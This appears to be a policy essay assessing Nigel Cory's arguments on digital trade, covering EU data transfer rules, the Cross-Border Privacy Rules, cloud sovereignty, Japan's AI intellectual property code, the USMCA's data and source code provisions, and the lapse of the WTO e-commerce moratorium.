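Even a favourable decision may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data and Europeans had too little redress. Each time, firms relying on the arrangement had to find another legal basis. The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, survived a challenge in a lower EU court in September 2025. It depends on an American executive order.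 The Trump administration has left the order in place but fired some of the officials involved, as Cory and Sinha note.

Defenders of the GDPR reply that data protection is a fundamental right under Article 8 of the EU's Charter, so the Commission cannot trade it away for market access any more than it could trade away the right to a fair trial. They add that the protection would mean little if firms could escape it by sending data abroad. By this argument, the United States is also partly responsible for the two failed arrangements and the legal uncertainty, because the court objected to American surveillance, which Washington could have changed.

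This is a good answer to the complaint that the rules are costly, but not to the complaint that they are uneven. If the right applies wherever the data goes, it should apply as strictly to transfers to China as to transfers to the United States. Cory and Sinha call Europe's long focus on American access "blinkered". They acknowledge that this is changing, and cite an Irish investigation of TikTok's transfers to China, which ended in a €530 million fine in May 2025.

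### Certifying companies instead of countries

Cory would rather judge the company that receives the data than the country it operates in. He prefers the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a certification system that began in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. A firm documents how it collects, uses and secures personal data. An approved auditor, called an accountability agent, checks those practices against the system's common requirements and certifies the firm if it meets them. The firm must renew its certificate every year, and a national regulator can act against a firm that breaks its commitments. Member countries keep their own privacy laws.

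The United States and several other members began moving the system out of APEC in 2022, partly because China opposed its growth there. When the global version launched in June 2025, it had about 100 certified companies, and their certificates covered more than 2,000 entities, including subsidiaries. Thirteen jurisdictions were taking part that October, including Japan, Canada, Singapore and, as an associate, the United Kingdom. Cory and Sinha admit that size is still "a hurdle", because a certificate is of little use until many countries accept it. They hope the United Kingdom, India and Indonesia will join.

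Critics consider the CBPR standards too low. The European Commission's 2019 adequacy decision for Japan does not let Japanese firms rely on CBPR certification to pass Europeans' data on to a third country. The Commission found the system's protection clearly weaker than Japan's own law combined with the extra safeguards Japan had promised. Auditing is another weak point, since firms pay the agents that certify them. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, the first American agent in the system, had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews for its own privacy seals, which were separate from CBPR certification but also paid for by the firms being certified.

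A more basic problem with substituting CBPR for adequacy is that an auditor can check how a company handles data but cannot stop a government from demanding it. Government access brought down both transatlantic arrangements. Cory and Sinha implicitly recognise this by proposing a parallel forum on government access, based on principles that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2022. With such a forum, their system would again involve judging countries as well as companies.

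Cory also supports Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's 2019 proposal that data should move freely among countries that trust one another's safeguards. The G7 adopted the phrase but has struggled to turn it into policy. According to Cory and Sinha, many officials informally define it as opposition to China's digital policies. The OECD is now working on narrower projects under that name, including ones on payment data and on technologies that let firms analyse data without exposing it. These may be useful, but they don't yet give companies legal permission to transfer data.

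### Cloud services and "AI sovereignty"

Some European governments want sensitive data kept on clouds that European companies own. Early drafts of an EU cloud security certificate would have reserved its highest grade for providers based in the EU and beyond the reach of foreign law. A 2024 draft dropped that condition, but France kept a similar one in its national certificate, which limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent of the provider. Cory objects to such rules in a 2023 ITIF article, *Europe's Cloud Security Regime Should Focus on Technology, Not Nationality*. He argues that security depends on a provider's controls rather than on who owns it or where its servers are.

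Supporters of the limits worry less about hackers than about the CLOUD Act, which also covers data that American providers store in Europe. A provider's ownership is therefore relevant to security for a defence ministry, but restricting it is hardly worth the extra cost for a city's library catalogue.

Cory applies similar reasoning to China. He and Sinha want the United States and its allies to define a "trusted" cloud by legal as well as technical criteria, which would separate American and allied providers from Chinese ones. American court oversight may justify that distinction, but in proposing it they concede that a provider's home country can matter, and a European government may set a stricter threshold than Cory would.

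In his House testimony, Cory said that the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 "expressly restricts market access for U.S. cloud providers". That is too strong, because the Commission wrote the framework to score bids for its own cloud contracts, and European companies remain free to buy from Amazon or Microsoft. American firms could still lose a good deal of public business if national governments adopted the same criteria.

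The same testimony describes restrictive "AI sovereignty" as the next stage of digital protectionism. AI sovereignty is a government's aim of keeping AI data, computing or models under national control. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026) agree that it can become a vehicle for protectionism and wasted public investment. They also think its aims are often legitimate, and that almost no country could build every part of AI itself, from minerals and chips to models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts some reliance on others and decides where to limit it.

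Cory's trade argument is weakest against the case for sovereignty that rests on fear of losing access to foreign technology. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, cites a sudden restriction of access to Anthropic's models as proof that countries depend on too few suppliers. His company sells an alternative, so he has an interest in saying so, but Cory and Sinha also report that American allies increasingly fear an arbitrary cut-off from chips and digital services. Open markets do not remove that fear, because a foreign supplier can still decide to leave or be told to. A subsidised national computing centre would provide some insurance without excluding any supplier. Cory's criticism applies more strongly to rules that force domestic buyers to use such a centre.

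### Japan's code on AI and intellectual property

In January 2026 Cory told Congress that countries copy European digital rules, including the AI Act, and then tighten them, a pattern he calls "copy-and-ratchet". South Korea's AI law, which took effect that month, resembles the Act in singling out high-impact uses. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so Korea copied part of the Act's structure and loosened the penalties.

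Japan followed a similar course in December 2025, when its Cabinet Office published a draft code on how AI developers should treat intellectual property. The draft, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, cited the AI Act as a reference. Under the code, the government would ask developers to publish an outline of their training data and methods, and to answer questions from people who suspect that a model was trained on their work.

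In *Japan's Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment* (April 2026), Cory accepted that the underlying concern was legitimate but said parts of the draft could not be carried out. The draft would let a user ask whether the training data contained anything "identical or similar" to an image the model had produced. Cory argued that developers of the largest models do not keep records detailed enough to answer, so the public register would fill up with excuses. He also objected that the draft set no clear period for keeping records and could expose trade secrets. He preferred two measures already in the draft: respecting the machine-readable notices that websites use to refuse automated copying, and using digital marks to identify AI-generated content.

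The government adopted the final code on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. Under the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the person asking must name a web address, and the developer only has to say whether its data included that address, if it can easily check. This is a much smaller task than searching billions of images for a likeness. The code no longer refers to the AI Act, is not legally binding and does not force firms to reveal trade secrets. A firm may decline to follow a principle if it explains why, and a reasoned statement that disclosure is technically impossible counts as an explanation.

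Cory's complaint about record-keeping is still valid, since firms are asked to keep training logs only for "a certain period of time". His forecast about the register may also come true, because the Cabinet Office will publish links to firms' statements without reviewing them. The code would then disappoint Japanese artists, but it is not much of a trade barrier, because it is voluntary and firms can answer that they are unable to comply.

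## Trade agreements as the alternative, and the case for room to regulate

Cory wants governments to promise by treaty that they will not confine data within their borders or demand a program's source code. The WTO's rules largely predate the internet, and Cory (2026) blames part of the spread of digital barriers on that gap in *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership*, his January testimony to the House. The model he defends most often is the digital trade chapter of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020.

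### The USMCA rules on data

Under Article 19.11, no member may prohibit or restrict the electronic transfer of information across borders, including personal information, when a company needs the transfer for its business. A government can still restrict transfers if this is necessary for a legitimate public policy objective, but the restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised trade barrier, or go further than the objective requires.

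Suppose Canada forbade clinics to send patient records to any country without a health privacy law. Privacy is a legitimate objective, so the dispute would be about the rest of the test. The United States might argue that encryption and a strict contract would protect patients equally well, making the ban a greater restriction than necessary. Canada would have to show that those measures would protect patients less well than the ban.

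Article 19.12 bars a government from requiring companies to use or locate computers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. The equivalent rule in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), an earlier pact among Pacific countries, has a public policy exception, but the USMCA's negotiators left it out. A government defending a local storage rule would have to rely on the USMCA's general exceptions, which cover matters such as public order, health and compliance with privacy law, or on its security exception.

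Cory and Sinha also credit the USMCA with covering financial data and recognising the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. Its financial chapter bans local storage rules as long as regulators have immediate and continuing access to records held abroad. If India had accepted such a rule, its central bank could have required access to payment data, but not that companies store it in India.

The US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement, also in force since 2020, has very similar rules on transfers, local computing and source code in Articles 11, 12 and 17. But it has no panel to hear disputes, so either government could break a rule without facing a formal ruling.

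### Source code and algorithms

Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, a government may not demand access to source code (the instructions that programmers write) or to algorithms expressed in that code as a condition for importing, selling or using a foreign company's software.

Suppose Canada required every AI developer to show its source code to a government office before sale. An American company selling software that sorts job applications could object even if Canadian companies faced the same requirement, because the article bans the requirement itself, not only unequal treatment. Now suppose Canada had no such law, but a regulator was investigating complaints from women that the software was rejecting them. The regulator could order the company to hand over the code for that investigation, as long as it protected the code from unauthorised disclosure.

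Cory lists demands for source code as a digital trade barrier, along with forced technology transfer. If an official leaked the code to a local rival, the rival would get much of what the developer had paid for. Cory had already objected to such demands in his 2020 submission on European AI rules, where he preferred to regulate how people use software.

Critics want auditors to be able to examine a system before it does harm. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, so she may never make the complaint that would justify a specific investigation. The article also permits disclosure only to regulators and courts, so it doesn't help independent researchers. And it is unclear whether a routine inspection of every high-risk product would count as a "specific" one.

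Source code may matter less for AI than either side supposes. A large model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights and training data, so an auditor would learn little from the code about which job applicants the model will reject. The auditor could learn more by submitting thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A law requiring that test before sale would not require access to source code, so Article 19.16 of the USMCA would not forbid it. It is less clear whether model weights count as an "algorithm" under the treaty. The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to the USMCA's approach, since authorities enforcing it can see a high-risk system's source code only if they make a reasoned request and other checks have proved insufficient.

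### Digital economy agreements

Cory also supports digital economy agreements, which combine rules on data with cooperation on newer subjects such as AI and digital identity. In the ITIF podcast *We Need to Remain Proactive About Supporting Digital Free Trade*, he named the agreements among Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Chile as one reason for hope while the WTO was "not up to the task".

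The Australia–Singapore agreement of 2020 shows how the combination works. It bans most restrictions on data transfers and most local storage rules, and is part of a trade agreement with a disputes procedure. On AI, the two governments agreed to share research and work toward compatible ethical and governance frameworks. This division makes sense because officials can revise guidance on testing AI systems every year, while a treaty takes years to renegotiate. If the two countries' guidance ends up similar, a developer can prepare one set of documents for both.

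The cooperation depends on both governments' willingness to continue it, however, since neither can take the other to a dispute panel for failing to agree on AI testing. Even the data rules are not always enforceable. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand excluded the articles on data transfers and local computing from the disputes procedure of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement they signed in 2020.

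### The American withdrawal of 2023

In 2019 the United States proposed USMCA-style rules in the Joint Statement Initiative, a negotiation on electronic commerce that came to involve about 90 WTO members. In late October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the parts on data flows, data localization and source code, as CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* describes. Katherine Tai, President Biden's US Trade Representative (USTR), made the decision.

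Tai objected to making trade commitments while Congress was still debating privacy, competition and AI, and members of both parties were drafting laws. Such commitments might forbid what Congress later chose to do. She said that getting ahead of these decisions would be "massive malpractice" and probably "policy suicide". She wanted to keep "policy space", meaning freedom to regulate without breaching a trade agreement.

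In an exchange with a congressman quoted by CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, Tai also said that the old American digital policy had treated what was good for a technology company as good for American workers and the whole economy. She wanted to hear from others besides the biggest firms.

Cory replied that December in ITIF's *USTR Tai’s Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023). He accepted that her sequence made sense "at one level", but argued that the Biden administration did not follow it elsewhere. It had issued an executive order on AI without an AI law, and had negotiated the Data Privacy Framework with the EU without a national privacy law. He also argued that a country did not need to finish writing its own privacy rules before promising not to discriminate against foreign firms.

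Cory wrote that the USMCA had not undermined California's Consumer Privacy Act and would not have prevented a proposed federal law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, because neither confined data to the country or singled out foreign companies. He added that the WTO talks also included careful regulators such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and that many participants had passed new digital laws after signing digital trade agreements. In his view, trade rules became a problem only when a law discriminated and restricted trade more than it needed to.

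Cory also argued that Tai was going against Congress, which had approved the USMCA by large majorities. Thirty-two senators from both parties had recently signed letters supporting digital trade, while five had signed Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter opposing it. He accused Tai of wanting other governments to target large American technology companies after Congress refused to pass new competition laws. He wrote that USTR's job was to defend American exporters and that the United States had the most to lose from restrictions on cloud services.

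Cory's examples show that Washington can act abroad before it legislates at home, but most of them are easier to reverse than a trade agreement. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while changing a treaty rule requires the consent of every member. Tai's position also gained some support in April 2024, when Congress banned data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, and again when the Justice Department later restricted bulk transfers to countries such as China. Cory and Sinha treat the Justice Department's programme as an instructive example, so even Cory's position requires a treaty that leaves room for restrictions that did not exist in 2019.

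That still does not justify withdrawing the proposals altogether. Tai could have asked for a broader security exception or a longer list of protected laws. The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* similarly argues that such agreements already leave governments room to regulate. Cory's claim about Tai's motives is harder to assess, because wanting room to regulate large companies at home is different from wanting Europe to discriminate against them.

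In ITIF's *China Gains as US Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations* (2023), Cory and the researcher Samm Sacks warned that American officials and companies would now find it harder to resist localization in countries where they compete with Chinese firms. In July 2024, the remaining negotiators published a text with no rules on data flows.

### Would the exceptions protect regulation?

*The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) makes a detailed legal case for leaving governments room to regulate. Rangel and Wallach work for Rethink Trade, a programme of an American anti-monopoly group. The paper begins with the word "restrict" in Article 19.11 of the USMCA. In a 2012 case about Chinese exports of raw materials, the WTO's Appellate Body read "restriction" to cover anything with "a limiting effect". If a panel read the USMCA the same way, even a tax on selling personal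 data could count as a restriction, because it would discourage some foreign sales.

A government would then have to rely on the exception, and they report that such defences rarely succeed. The USMCA's test is based on the WTO's general exceptions, which governments had invoked 48 times by early 2022, failing 46 times. Many failed because a panel thought a less restrictive measure would have been enough.

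Their most striking example is a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' photos without proper consent. If Everalbum had been Canadian, Canada could have argued that the order restricted the flow of data the company needed for its business. The FTC would then have had to show that deletion was necessary and that a fine, for instance, would not have been enough.

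Such a challenge is possible but would probably fail. A panel might well find that Article 19.11 did not apply, because an order to delete a model applies wherever the model is and does not depend on anyone sending data across a border. The 2012 ruling would not bind a USMCA panel. The company also could not bring the case itself and would have to persuade its government to do so.

The figure of 46 failures in 48 covers only cases that another government thought worth bringing, so it cannot show how an ordinary privacy law would fare. A government that loses may also be able to keep the law's purpose and change only how it applies the law. In 1998 the United States lost a case over its ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, but it then applied the ban more evenly and won in 2001. Even so, the burden of proof falls on the government that regulates, and a small country might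 drop a sensible rule to avoid the expense of defending it.

Cory answers that a narrow exception separates real regulation from protectionism, since a government with a good reason can meet the test. AEI's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules* similarly points to a "clear public policy exception" in the USMCA. The agreement's article on data transfers has such an exception, but its article on local computing does not, and its article on source code has only the allowance for regulators and courts.

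The real disagreement is over who should decide whether a rule is necessary. Rangel and colleagues compare three agreements that answer this differently:

| Agreement | Rule on data transfers | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA | No prohibition or restriction | Measure must be necessary, must not discriminate arbitrarily and must restrict no more than needed |
| Mercosur (South American bloc), 2021 | Members must allow transfers | Measure must serve a legitimate objective and not discriminate arbitrarily; no necessity test |
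| EU–New Zealand, 2022 | Bans listed forms of data localization | Each side may adopt the privacy measures it "deems appropriate" |

All three prohibit requirements for local computing facilities, so governments can reject localization without accepting the USMCA's test for every other restriction. The EU–New Zealand version would give Cory much of what he wants on local servers. But it would also mean that a trade panel could not review the EU's adequacy system, which he regards as one of the main barriers.

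Rangel and colleagues also warn that trade rules could expose American security measures, including the 2024 law on data brokers, to legal challenge. This is a good argument against the WTO text, which borrows an older security exception that panels have read narrowly, twice ruling against the United States. The argument is weaker against the USMCA, which lets each government decide what its essential security requires.

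Governments have made little use of these rules. Cory and Sinha note that by October 2025 no CPTPP member had brought a case against Vietnam over its data localization. Vietnam's partners had agreed not to challenge its cybersecurity law until January 2024, but they brought no case in the 21 months after that. This record gives little support to critics who expect trade panels to strike down data laws. It is also a problem for Cory, because Vietnam accepted a treaty against localization and still localized data.

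By contrast, recent American agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia oblige the partner to let data move across "trusted borders" but place no matching duty on the United States. Rangel and colleagues infer that Washington is still wary of limiting its own choices. It may also have had the bargaining power to avoid such a duty. Cory welcomed the Trump administration's use of trade talks to remove digital barriers, but he and Sinha said it was unclear whether anyone could enforce the results. By January 2026 he was citing anecdotal reports that Indonesia, India, South Korea and Thailand were looking for ways out of their promises.

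The USMCA also has an end date. It expires in 2036 unless all three governments confirm in writing that they want a 16-year extension. The treaty set a joint review for 1 July 2026, and if they don't all agree to extend it then, they must review it every year. The digital chapter binds them in the meantime.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software, and they kept renewing this e-commerce moratorium for almost 28 years. Cory urged Congress to support a permanent one. He argued that it gives companies predictability, and that duties on data would be complicated to collect and would fall hardest on small firms and cloud-based services. Collection would be complicated because a downloaded program, unlike a box of discs inspected at a port, may reach its buyer in pieces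 from servers in several countries.

Some developing countries object that they lose revenue as films, books and games move online. In 2019 Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN trade agency UNCTAD, estimated the potential loss at about $10 billion a year for developing countries and less than $300 million for rich ones. She used the highest tariffs that countries may charge under WTO commitments, which are often well above the tariffs they actually charge. The OECD estimated in 2023 that the revenue given up averaged about 0.1 percent of total government revenue.

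The think tank ECIPE replied to the revenue objection in 2019 that India would lose about 49 times as much in GDP as the duties raised, and Indonesia about 160 times as much. These ratios do not fully answer the objection, which is about government revenue rather than GDP. Value-added tax is a better answer, because the moratorium does not prevent governments from charging it on foreign digital services, and it raises money from local and foreign suppliers alike.

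The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, when the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without agreement. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes that this was the first lapse since 1998. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. Delegates from Africa, South America and Asia who spoke to Third World Network, an organisation critical of trade liberalisation, put much of the blame on the US for centring its agenda on a permanent moratorium. The US had softened that demand by the end, so both accounts may be partly right.

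The lapse does not itself impose duties, since each government would have to introduce its own. The United States says dozens of countries have promised it that they will not, and it has invited others to join a separate agreement. The WTO's General Council meeting in October again ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Another group of countries is already trying to bring such a ban into force. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* explains that the text from the Joint Statement Initiative prohibits duties on electronic transmissions. Two days before the moratorium lapsed, several signatories, including Canada, announced interim arrangements to apply the text, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

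Cory told Congress in January that the text was a useful baseline, but the administration has since challenged its place in the WTO. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that China and Singapore defended the interim arrangements in July. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States criticised the WTO's director-general in October for accepting the deposit of the agreement, while the EU defended her. Cory had hoped in the podcast that the negotiators would expel China, but China is now helping to defend the agreement against American objections.

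### What Cory asked of Congress

The Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) let developing countries export many goods to the United States duty-free until it lapsed at the end of 2020. Congress was considering how to renew it in September 2023, when Cory proposed in ITIF's *Reforming the Generalized System of Preferences* that lawmakers make digital trade barriers an explicit test of eligibility. A country that kept them could lose its duty-free access. Because he did not trust Tai's office to apply the test, he also wanted more reporting to Congress, and pointed to a Senate bill that would have required the president to assess every country at least once every three years.

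He argued that the threat had already helped dissuade Indonesia and Thailand from adopting data localization. In 2019 Indonesia sent $2.7 billion of goods to the United States under the programme, or 13.6 percent of American imports from the country. American digital exports to Indonesia were worth only $222 million in 2021.

The comparison overstates the American leverage, because goods that lost the preference could still be sold at the normal duty. If that duty averaged 5 percent, the added cost on $2.7 billion of goods would be about $135 million a year. It would also fall on exporters of ordinary goods who had no part in writing data rules. Cory also misstates some of the digital trade at stake. He puts American digital exports to Brazil at $4.4 billion in 2021, but his own table gives that figure for 2010 and $3.3 billion for 2021, a fall of 24 percent.

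By January 2026 he was proposing rewards alongside the penalties. The United States would offer help with cloud security, digital identity and AI governance. Two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, would give priority to digital projects in countries where Chinese suppliers compete. Governments that targeted American firms would face escalating trade measures. He also wanted a public scoreboard of digital barriers, and he wanted the United States to object to draft laws earlier, before governments became committed to them.

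He asked Congress to presume that localization, unique national certificates and forced disclosure restrict trade unless they are clearly necessary and proportionate. Other countries could apply the same presumption to American laws. The Defense Department generally requires contractors to keep its cloud data in the United States, and Montana bans storing genetic data collected in the state in countries under American sanctions. Washington could probably justify the Defense Department rule as a security measure, and the USMCA's digital chapter does not cover government data. Montana might have more trouble explaining why even encrypted genetic data would be unsafe in every sanctioned country.
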